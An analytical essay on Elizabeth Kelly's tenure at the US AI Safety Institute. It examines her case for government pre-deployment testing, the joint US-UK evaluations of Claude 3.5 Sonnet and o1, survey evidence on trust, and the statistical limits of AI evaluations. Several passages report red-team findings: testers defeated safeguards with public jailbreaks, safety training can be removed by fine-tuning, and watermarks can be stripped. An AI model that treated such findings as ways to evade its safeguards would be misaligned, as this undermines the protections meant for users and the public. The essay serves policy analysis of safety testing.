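# Elizabeth Kelly's Case for Government Testing of Frontier AI Before Release

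## Kelly, the US AI Safety Institute and the testing it was set up to do

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department that tested advanced AI models before companies released them. She held the post from February 2024 to February 2025, and in June 2025 the department renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. She focused on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. Kelly argued that government needs its own technical staff to test these models, that safety builds trust, which leads to adoption and innovation, and that the science behind the tests is immature.

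Kelly's background is in law and policy. According to her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), she has a law degree from Yale and a master's in comparative social policy from Oxford, and worked in the Obama White House. She then ran operations at United Income, a financial-technology start-up she says she co-founded. After Capital One bought the company, she stayed on as a senior vice president at Capital One's investing arm. Under President Biden, she returned to the White House as an economic adviser working on financial regulation and technology.

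That job led her to work on the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Tharin Pillay, who interviewed her for TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), describes her as one of its lead drafters. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credits her slightly more narrowly, as a driving force behind the order's domestic parts. It lists competition, privacy, workers and consumers, but does not mention the provisions on testing models.

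### An office inside a standards agency

In an August 2024 interview transcribed by the Washington AI Network (2024), Kelly called the institute "very much a creature of" Biden's order, although the order does not mention it. The two are connected through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The order, printed in full in the Federal Register (2023), gave the department 270 days to produce, through NIST, guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails. It also required NIST to start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, and named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

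Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in a press release that day, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute would be part of NIST and would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly director on 7 February 2024. On 21 May NIST published a strategic vision for the institute, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

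The institute was small and had little money. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who was a senior adviser there from April 2024 to January 2025, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that he was roughly the fifth person to join. Stanford lent him to the government at no charge. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the now standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, started the same day. Reich says that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so it relied on what he calls "couch change" from the department's budget. Kelly gave TIME a somewhat different account, quoting senators as saying "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million". Britain's equivalent, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), had about £50 million a year, by the estimate of one of Kelly's interviewers. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Future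 of AI Innovation Act, would have given the American institute a basis in statute, and Kelly was citing its progress in August 2024, according to the host's page for the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). Reich says the institute still had no such basis when he left.

Kelly described the work as testing, guidance and research. Her slides for a NIST meeting on 11 June 2024, which share a file with *AI Innovation Lab*, by Tabassi (2024), gave more detail on each. Testing meant a new government capability to examine frontier models directly, starting with abilities that could threaten national security, and to pass the findings back to developers. Guidance meant advice on how to test models, reduce their risks and detect AI-generated content. Research covered more basic questions, such as how to interpret what goes on inside a model. By August, the third item on Kelly's list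 had changed from research to building a "global ecosystem" of AI safety.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pressed Kelly on why one office should do all of this. He would have expected the National Science Foundation to do the basic research and something like the road-safety agency to do the testing. Kelly answered, in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), that so much about these models remained unknown that each kind of work had to inform the others, and that NIST was a natural place to combine them. NIST had a century of experience in laboratory science, had already written a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that organisations in many countries used, and knew how to run large consortia with industry. The institute's own consortium had about 280 members, including AI companies, universities and civil-society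 groups.

NIST also writes standards and leaves enforcement to others, and the institute inherited that role. Kelly told Allen it was "not a regulatory organization". She said existing regulators already had authority over particular uses of AI, such as lending or hiring decisions, whereas her office looked at the underlying models and needed to stay nimble. Its guidance was therefore voluntary. The first substantial piece, a July 2024 draft on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful models, set out seven objectives and was released for public comment. Allen suggested that the guidance might still matter because a bank's technology chief could take it to Google or Microsoft and ask whether they were following it. Kelly agreed, and added that the government buys AI systems too.

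### What happens in a pre-deployment test

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The institute's first published case is the best guide to how it does this testing. In autumn 2024, its staff and colleagues from UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their technical report describes the procedure (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

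Anthropic gave both institutes access to the unreleased model for a limited period. The testers first ran trials on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems in their own set-up that might have made the model look weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment before running the full set of evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and it usually gives a score.

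The tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. In some, the model answered questions and, in most cases, another model marked the answers, with a person checking, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Scientific experts also watched the model at work to better understand its limits, and red-teamers tried to get around its safeguards with prompts.

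In other tests the model had to complete tasks on a computer, so the testers needed scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and error handling that let a model carry out a task of many steps. They used a simple loop. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action. The software turned the proposal into a command, ran it in an isolated software environment and added the result to the record. It repeated these steps until the model finished or reached the step limit. Where a user could easily check success and try again, the testers reported Pass@N, the share of tasks on which the model succeeded at least once in N attempts.

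A score alone is of little use for judging how much danger a new model adds, because a would-be attacker can already use the models on the market. The institutes therefore ran the same tests on three existing models, called reference models: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They had tuned their scaffolding mainly to the two Claude models, which made them less likely to miss a real jump in ability but also biased the comparison somewhat against OpenAI's models. They acknowledged this and warned readers not to use the scores to choose between products.

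The institutes then gave their findings to Anthropic, which released the model on 22 October and disclosed the joint test in the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The two governments published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. NIST reports that in a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, the institutes again compared the model with reference models and shared their findings with the developer before release.

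No step in this sequence produces a pass or a fail. US AISI and UK AISI began their report by warning readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release", and Anthropic still made the release decision. Reich says the staff were "always at pains" to explain that they did not certify models as safe. Their own cabinet secretary made that harder to explain in a November 2024 speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*. Raimondo said that a system should not come out if "we can't certify" that it is safe, which implied a power the institute did not have. A few paragraphs later she said, correctly, that the institute was not a regulator.

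### Commitments, reports and tests

Three easily confused arrangements from 2023 and 2024 involved AI companies, the federal government and safety testing. Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, Biden's order required reporting on very large models, and the institute ran its own tests.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release. More companies joined later; Kelly put the total at 16 in August 2024, after Apple had signed up. Both Kelly and Reich have described these promises as the origin of the institute's access to unreleased models. However, the White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, does not mention a government tester.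 It provides only for independent experts to do part of the testing and for the companies to share information with governments. Allen remembered wondering at the time who in the US government was qualified to do the testing.

The reporting duty, unlike the commitments, was compulsory. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department settled on other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Kelly told Allen that most models then on the market had taken about 10^25, a tenth of the general threshold. A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its red-teaming, but it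 did not have to hand over the model.

Those reports went to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had still not finalised the detailed rules in July 2024. Allen said he would have expected Kelly to be in charge. Her office was indirectly involved, because the order would eventually have companies report the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance, but it neither collected the reports nor enforced the requirement. President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

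The institute's own tests relied on voluntary agreements rather than on the fact sheet or the Defense Production Act. Under these memoranda, a company gives the institute access to its models without being legally required to. Kelly was still negotiating the agreements in mid-August 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed before the end of the month.

Kelly also did not want to use the order's threshold to decide which models to test. She told CSIS that the institute was "not focused just on" models above 10^26 operations, but on those with a substantial increase in capabilities, because smaller, more efficient models kept doing better than their size suggested on science and general-knowledge benchmarks. She named Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o as examples. The institute's first published test, three months later, was of an upgraded Sonnet. Her standard is harder to apply in advance.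 A company can work out before training whether a model will cross a computing threshold, but someone has to examine the model, or at least see its scores, to know that its abilities have jumped. The institute depended on developers for that early information.

### Kelly's talks and interviews

Kelly made her case mostly in the second half of 2024, in appearances that survive as transcripts, recordings or press reports:

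- **26 June:** a panel at the AWS Summit, Amazon's cloud-computing conference in Washington, covered in Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024).
- **26 July:** two interviews with POLITICO's Steven Overly, one for a podcast, POLITICO Tech's *It's a big deadline day for Biden's AI executive order*, and one for a newsletter, *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly* (Overly, 2024).
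- **31 July:** the conversation with Allen at CSIS.
- **12 August:** an interview with Tammy Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network, before an audience at Johns Hopkins University's Washington centre.
- **5 September:** the TIME interview, which the magazine condensed for publication.
- **Around the end of October:** an episode of EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast that Miriam Vogel hosts.
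- **10 December:** an appearance at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York, the subject of Reuters' *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (2024).

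## Why Kelly said government needs its own testers, and whether testing builds trust

At CSIS in July 2024, Kelly said that AI companies have "a real incentive to get this right", because a serious accident would hold back innovation. Gregory Allen added that customers would buy more of a product if it were safer. He asked why, given those incentives, government should build its own capacity instead of leaving the work to industry and academia.

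Kelly began by noting that, less than two years after ChatGPT launched, models were scoring higher and higher on science benchmarks and learning to handle images and sound as well as text. She expected that pace to continue. She said government had a role in giving citizens confidence in the models that companies release and in preventing misuse.

She also said that national security and public safety are "a pretty core government function", and that much of the relevant expertise is spread across separate agencies. The defence and intelligence agencies understand cyberattacks, and the health, energy and homeland security departments understand biological risks. Her office would gather that knowledge and bring it to the companies. She told the Washington AI Network in August that colleagues across government were also helping her staff produce threat models, which set out who might misuse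 a system and how.

Kelly's remaining reason was that labs, research institutions and nonprofits were each producing their own standards and best practices. She wanted one "gold standard" that would keep rising as the models improved.

The point about expertise is the hardest to rebut, because a lab can hire a virologist but not the intelligence services. High stakes and fast progress show that somebody should test these models carefully, but not that the government should. The need for a common standard is a good reason for NIST to publish guidance. NIST could in principle do that without testing anything, though Kelly thought the guidance would be worse. The US government was also not the only one able to test models. Kelly acknowledged in August that UK AISI was already doing so, but said her own institute had a unique role because the companies are American.

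The standard economic argument for government testing is that a company's incentives protect its customers better than they protect strangers. A bank that buys a chatbot cares whether it invents figures or leaks account details, but has much less reason to care whether someone elsewhere uses the same model to make a pathogen. Kelly's emphasis on national security fits this argument well, but she did not make it to Allen, preferring to describe the interests of companies and government as shared.

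That preference was clearest in August, when Tammy Haddad suggested that the institute was both the industry's partner and its watchdog, with "different hats for different days". "I wouldn't quite put it that way," Kelly replied. She said everyone wanted safe systems because an accident would impede innovation. She had a practical reason to avoid being called a watchdog, since she was negotiating for access that the companies could refuse. But her reply undercuts her answer to Allen, because a public tester adds less the more closely the companies' interests match the public's. She still wanted companies held to account, and said in the same interview that outside researchers and the companies' own evaluators should help do this, using information that the institute's draft guidance urged developers to publish.

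### Staff, offices and money

Building capacity mostly meant hiring. By August 2024 Kelly had recruited people from AI labs and leading PhD programmes to work alongside NIST's scientists, and her team included ethicists and anthropologists. Conrad Stosz, the main drafter of the White House's rules on how federal agencies use AI, started as head of policy on the day of the Washington AI Network interview.

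About half the team worked in San Francisco. Kelly said an office there was one of the first things she asked Raimondo for, before she even had the job. It put her staff near the companies and the academics who study them, and it let her recruit people who did not want to leave the Bay Area. Many had never worked in government, and she said being able to offer them Macs was "incredibly important" for attracting and keeping them.

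Kelly described the institute's funding differently to different audiences. When TIME asked whether she had what she needed, after press reports of mould and leaks in NIST's buildings, she said the institute "absolutely" had the resources to fulfil its mandate, though in the same interview she quoted the senators who thought $10 million far too little. A few weeks earlier, before an audience that included congressional staff, she had stressed that the work was "resource intensive" and that the president's budget had requested "far, far more". She said more money would let the institute study a wider range of harms and do more basic science. She also expected a supplement from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology.

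Both accounts can be true if the office had a modest mandate but larger ambitions. Kelly also told TIME that her budget went further because of the talent she was attracting and the resources available in companies, universities and civil society. But relying on the resources of companies whose products it tests makes the office less independent.

### From safety to innovation

Kelly's broader claim was that testing would help the economy. "Safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation," she told TIME, and she repeated the idea throughout 2024 with different verbs. In June, she said that safety "breeds" trust, attributing the idea to the Biden administration, Washington Technology reported. At CSIS she said that safety "promotes" trust, and from August that it "enables" it. "Breeds" is a prediction that adoption will follow, while the vaguer "enables" could mean that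 adoption will stall without trust, or only that trust makes adoption easier.

At CSIS she used the line to answer people who think safety means slowing down. Allen had brought up an open letter that called for a pause in AI research until safety caught up. Kelly said she did not see safety and innovation as at odds, and that the way for safety to keep pace was to put more resources into it. Allen agreed and offered what he called an imperfect analogy, that few people would buy an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames. Kelly later cited American aircraft safety requirements, which other countries had adopted.

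This is a good answer to someone who worries that safety work will put customers off, but a weaker one to the people who wanted a pause. They were concerned about the development of more powerful models, so they see faster innovation as part of the problem.

The claim that safety leads to trust assumes that people can tell when a model is safe. Drivers hear about cars that catch fire, but few customers will learn whether a model would have helped a stranger build a weapon. An official test can inform them only if the results reach them and they believe the source. The institute published its first results after the model was released, so early customers had to decide without them. If people ignored official results, or believed them only when their own party was in power, that would weaken the claim.

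In arguing that trust would lead to adoption, Kelly assumed that distrust holds people back from using AI, rather than cost, habit or a lack of useful things to do with it. Rising use alongside flat or falling trust would count against her. ChatGPT is an awkward case for her argument. She remarked in August that nobody would have predicted it would become the fastest-growing consumer product of all time, and it did so before her institute existed.

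The last step assumes that widespread use leads to new products and discoveries, perhaps by bringing in money and ideas. The causation can also run the other way, since better models attract more users. Kelly's examples of innovation included drug discovery, individualised education and the early detection of illness, which depend more on laboratories, schools and hospitals than on office work. So far the changes at work look modest. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of employees in organisations that had brought in AI said in May 2026 that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Large gains could still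 come later, or in a few specialised fields.

### The case for leaving it to the market

The argument against a government tester starts with what Kelly conceded to Allen. A company that releases a dangerous model can lose customers and face lawsuits. Large buyers can demand evidence of safety, and private firms will compete to supply it. A government test adds a step before release, which is a disadvantage when rivals are moving quickly.

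An official test can also reassure people too much. A buyer who hears that federal scientists have examined a model may stop checking it, even if the scientists said plainly that they had not cleared it for release. Raimondo herself talked about certifying systems, which shows how easily that misunderstanding arises. This objection accepts Kelly's claim that testing builds trust, but holds that the more people trust a test, the more harm it does when it misses something.

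Vice President JD Vance made a political case against regulating AI too heavily at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the month Kelly left the institute. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", in which companies can launch something new without asking permission.

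Vance was criticizing regulation, especially Europe's, not Kelly or voluntary testing. His speech is relevant to her case because he treated attention to safety as a disadvantage in the race to develop AI, and Kelly denied that it was.

*A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), published a month later by the Washington think tank Brookings, supports the institute, though not Kelly's remarks specifically. It is blunter than Kelly about why companies need outside testers, saying that in their rush to build capable models they "can shortchange" protection against real risks. It argues that a voluntary public testing body would improve companies' financial incentives, because buyers would learn what a model can do and how well its developer has controlled the risks. It also argues that only government can bring all the relevant parties together to agree on what to measure.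 Brookings agrees with Kelly on innovation, warning that rushing untrustworthy models to market will "scare away" customers.

Its examples help the institute's case less than they first appear to. One is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm Enkrypt AI found R1 more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material related to chemical and biological weapons. This shows that a developer released a poorly protected model, but a private firm found the problem.

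Brookings also points to NIST's work on facial recognition. Since 2017 NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product. This is probably the best precedent for Kelly's argument, but her institute did not intend its scores for choosing between products. In the institute's first joint test with UK AISI, the testers got past Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat such safeguards. Buyers should want to know that, but it gives them a reason for caution and would not make them trust the model more.

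### Use rose while trust did not

Surveys since Kelly left make the link between trust and adoption look weak. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) found that 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2026, Gallup found 53% did, and daily use had doubled to 16%. Use outside work grew too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

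Public trust in AI did not rise afterwards. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026 only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, almost unchanged from a year earlier. Over the same period, the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, described this as adoption with "deep hesitation, not deep trust". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

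If Kelly meant that people will not adopt AI until they trust it, these figures are strong evidence against her claim. Gallup attributes widespread use at work to support from managers. In organisations that had adopted AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager backed it were 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. That is a correlation, and managers may be keenest where AI is most useful, but it suggests that much of what drives adoption has little to do with safety.

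The evidence is consistent with a weaker version of Kelly's claim, that distrust limits how far people rely on AI. Gallup's 53% includes people who use it only a few times a year. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of American workers do not use AI for work even once a month. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both to read them, and 3% were content with the AI alone. People may try a chatbot they distrust and still refuse to let it make important decisions. That reluctance matters to Kelly's argument because early detection of illness was one of the benefits she hoped for.

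People who use AI trust it more. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in a 2025 survey, 46% of users at least somewhat trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Trust may lead people to use AI, as Kelly held, or familiarity may lead them to trust it. If familiarity had a strong effect, average trust should have risen as use spread. But Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust was low and largely unchanged in the next round of the survey, in June 2026.

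These surveys provide little evidence on whether testing itself builds trust. Their questions were about whether AI gives reliable information or makes fair decisions, whereas the institute tested mainly for security risks. A model could do well on the institute's tests and still invent a legal citation. None of the surveys compared people who had seen an official test result with people who had not, which would have checked Kelly's claim directly.

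Polls show strong support for testing, though people are less sure that government should do it. Vigers and Lall found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. In June 2026, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether an Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

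Trust in government also depends on who is in power. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. If trust in official AI tests follows this pattern, the same result from the same scientists could reassure different people after each change of president.

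Kelly told audiences that they did not have to choose between safety and speed, but most Americans say they would choose safety. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Her case for public testing therefore does not need the promise of faster adoption. AI use has grown without trust, which weakens the commercial argument for testing but strengthens her argument that the high stakes justify it, because more people now depend on systems that they doubt and cannot check.

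## Whether the science of measuring AI was ready for the task

Kelly was frank about how little anyone knew. When POLITICO's Steven Overly asked her in July 2024 to name an overhyped technology, she chose the ones meant to make AI safe. She said jailbreaks were too easy, and that people could remove a model's safety measures by training it further and strip out the watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

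Her view had barely changed by December, when she told the Reuters NEXT conference that policymakers could hardly recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". At CSIS in July, she had promised guidance by the end of the year on the best techniques for handling AI-generated content. Now she said the authorities could not yet devise guidance for industry because watermarks were still too easy to tamper with.

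Kelly took all this as a reason to start testing rather than wait for better science. At CSIS, she said testing, research and guidance would improve one another in a "virtuous cycle". She said governments usually issue guidance and consider the job done, but hers would keep revising its advice because "what is true now may not be true in six months".

This is sound for safeguards, since nobody can learn which ones work without trying to break them. But the cycle only helps if the tests are reliable. If a test's result depends heavily on who runs it and how, mistakes will get into the guidance along with the findings. Under Kelly, the institute published two pre-deployment tests, both done jointly with UK AISI, in enough detail for others to check them.

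### The two joint tests

The test of OpenAI's o1 covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. NIST reports that the earlier test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covered safeguards, which the testers usually got past.

US AISI's cyber test was a public set of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. In each one, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The fastest human teams had taken between two minutes and almost 25 hours per puzzle. UK AISI used 47 challenges and had 32 of them written privately, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Its experts graded each challenge by the skill it required, with "apprentice" level meaning one to three years of professional experience.

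US AISI tested each model's ability to develop AI by asking it to improve a set of smaller machine-learning models. A score of 0% meant the model made no improvement, and 100% meant it matched the best human result. The headline scores come from NIST for Sonnet and from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best reference model | o1 (December) | Best reference model |
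|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In biology, US AISI gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical research. Both did about as well as the reference models and mostly worse than human experts, although Sonnet with software tools slightly beat the experts on DNA and protein sequences. During the o1 test, US AISI rewrote some questions so that the model had to supply its own answer, and scores generally fell. That suggests the models had been gaining marks by ruling out wrong options. The stricter format was also flawed, because it gave no credit for near misses such as 380 when the answer was 379.

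Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the o1 test by reading logs of the models' attempts and judging how realistic the tasks were. Kelly had said only government could bring this expertise together. The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as the reference models, except that it could solve some additional cryptography puzzles.

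### What four tasks can prove

On the US cyber test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%), so o1's ten-point lead was a difference of four tasks.

How much those four tasks prove depends partly on how the testers counted successes. US AISI and UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, according to their technical report. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would get credit for the task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). o1's lead is smaller when measured by the average success rate per attempt, at 34.5% against 29.8%.

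o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them did. It cracked one of those puzzles in all ten attempts, although four reference models had failed it 40 times between them. That is strong evidence of an ability the others lacked. It solved another in three attempts out of ten and the last only once, so a rerun could easily have produced a score of 17.

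US AISI reported the two scores as 45% plus or minus 8.0 points and 35% plus or minus 7.6. These margins are standard errors, which estimate how much a score would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 11 points, more than the 10-point gap.

That calculation understates the evidence for o1, because both models faced the same tasks. A fairer comparison uses only the four tasks on which their results differed, and o1 won all four. If each had been a coin toss, o1 would have won all four one time in 16. This suggests that o1 was better, but it falls short of the one-in-20 standard that researchers commonly use. The test showed that o1 could solve some tasks the others could not, but it did not establish whether o1 was better at hacking in general.

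UK AISI's results pointed the other way, with o1 solving 36% of apprentice-level tasks and the best reference model, the upgraded Sonnet, solving 46%. These figures are even less reliable. The technical report's opening summary gives o1 46%, level with Sonnet, while its detailed results and the published summary give 36%. Sonnet had also scored only 36% in November, when it solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks. In December it solved six of 13, which raised its score by ten points, as much as the gap between the two models.

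### When the same model gets a different score

In November, Sonnet scored 57% on improving machine-learning models, nine points ahead of the best reference model. A month later, Sonnet was one of the reference models, and the best of them scored only 49%. The o1 technical report by US AISI and UK AISI gives Sonnet a score of 48.6%, just behind OpenAI's o1-preview.

US AISI changed several things between the November and December tests. According to the US AISI and UK AISI report on Sonnet, each model in November had five attempts per task, with up to 60 messages and ten hours per attempt, though most attempts finished within four hours. In December, the model had ten attempts, with 100 messages and two hours of tool running time. The testers also adapted their scaffolding because o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The December results table lists eight tasks, although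 the text refers to nine.

The missing task, predicting house prices, does not explain the drop, because Sonnet's average also fell on the eight tasks in both tables, from 58% to 49%. Extra attempts would not lower an average except by chance, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation because Sonnet fell from 79% to 53% on one image-recognition task, far outside the reported margins. The November test used a pre-release version of Sonnet, which might have differed from the public one. But the older Sonnet, which had been on sale since June, fell even further on the same eight tasks, from 44% to 30%. That suggests the set-up was responsible, but neither report explains the drop or includes a test of which change caused it.

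Comparisons within one report are safer, since every model went through much the same procedure. But Sonnet's November lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant, according to the technical report. NIST published the 57% and 48% with only a general warning that smaller differences might fall within the margins of error. The 48% is also hard to trace, because the technical report's table lists 46% for the best reference model. In the same table, GPT-4o's nine task scores average 34%, but the total printed beneath them is 22.5%.

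The choice of headline figure also affected how the models ranked. For the cyber tasks, the institutes' headline figure was the share solved at least once in ten attempts, but for machine learning it was the average across attempts. If they had also used the best of ten attempts for machine learning, o1 would have finished ahead of o1-preview, by 81% to 78%.

Some results did hold steady. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 US cyber tasks in November and 14 in December.

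A smaller exercise that autumn showed how such differences arise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's freely downloadable model. On school maths problems, Singapore's institute initially scored the model at 89.9%, more than five points below the American score. The teams compared code and traced the differences to how their software picked out the model's answers and how long it let those answers run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for Britain.

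On a reading test, the model scored 82.7% when the American team refined its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, and 73.3% when the British team gave it only basic instructions. Neither team had made a mistake, because the Americans were measuring what the model could do with careful prompting and the British were measuring how it responded to a plain request. The higher score is usually more relevant to security risks, since a determined attacker will prompt the model carefully too.

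The exercise supports Kelly's argument for learning by testing. By working together, the three institutes found a fault in a simple maths test, and they then discussed agreeing their methods in advance. The exercise also shows that this work was at an early stage in late 2024, when three governments were still learning how to get the same score from the same model on problems written for schoolchildren.

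### Results that arrived after the release

The institutes published their Sonnet results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. They published their o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released that model. The companies could use the tests when making decisions about release, but the results came out too late to reassure the public on launch day.

Publishing sooner would have left the testers less time to find their own mistakes. With o1, they ran the full set of evaluations, found bugs, fixed what they could and ran everything again, but some errors still appeared in the published version.

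The published results also came from a slightly different version of o1 than the public product. US AISI and UK AISI noted that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, and that one better adapted to using tools might have scored higher.

### Proof of safety or early warning

Some doubts about this kind of testing would remain even with better statistics. Two weeks before Kelly's appointment, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argued that evaluations were not yet rigorous enough for high-stakes decisions. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, cited research in which small changes to a prompt's format moved some models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. It also noted that low scores are hard to interpret, because someone may later find a prompt that brings out an ability the testers missed. Aviation took decades to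 get from its first experiments to safety rules backed by statistics, and Apollo thought AI evaluation was still near the start of a similar process.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more basic objection, to the whole field rather than to Kelly. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for instance, is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. To avoid writing any, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, so the best defences are spam filters and lists of dangerous websites. On this view, no test of a model on its own can show that it is safe.

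McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, draw a similar contrast: traditional engineering judges a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, whereas work on frontier models mostly looks at dangers that do not depend on where anyone uses the models. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but argues that some protections belong in the model and that working out which takes skill.

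Kelly's institute had disclaimed any such proof in both technical reports, but some of its supporters read more into the results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to authorise the institute, wrote of the Sonnet results that in any other industry a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall. Sonnet could not have failed, because the institutes had set no pass mark. The group had a stronger case when it argued that such easily defeated safeguards deserved more government attention.

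The tests can give early warning, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want them. They want testers to find out what attackers can now do with the best models, so that others can prepare defences. They also think outsiders should lead the work, because a company that discovers its model is good at hacking must then admit to releasing it knowingly. That is a better argument for an independent tester than the shared interests Kelly usually stressed, though it does not require the tester to be a government.

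Early warning also requires less precision. A model that solves a hacking task can clearly do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time, so such tests are better at detecting a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. Even fairly crude tests can catch a big jump in ability. If o1 had solved 30 of the 40 cyber tasks instead of 18, the error margins would hardly have mattered.

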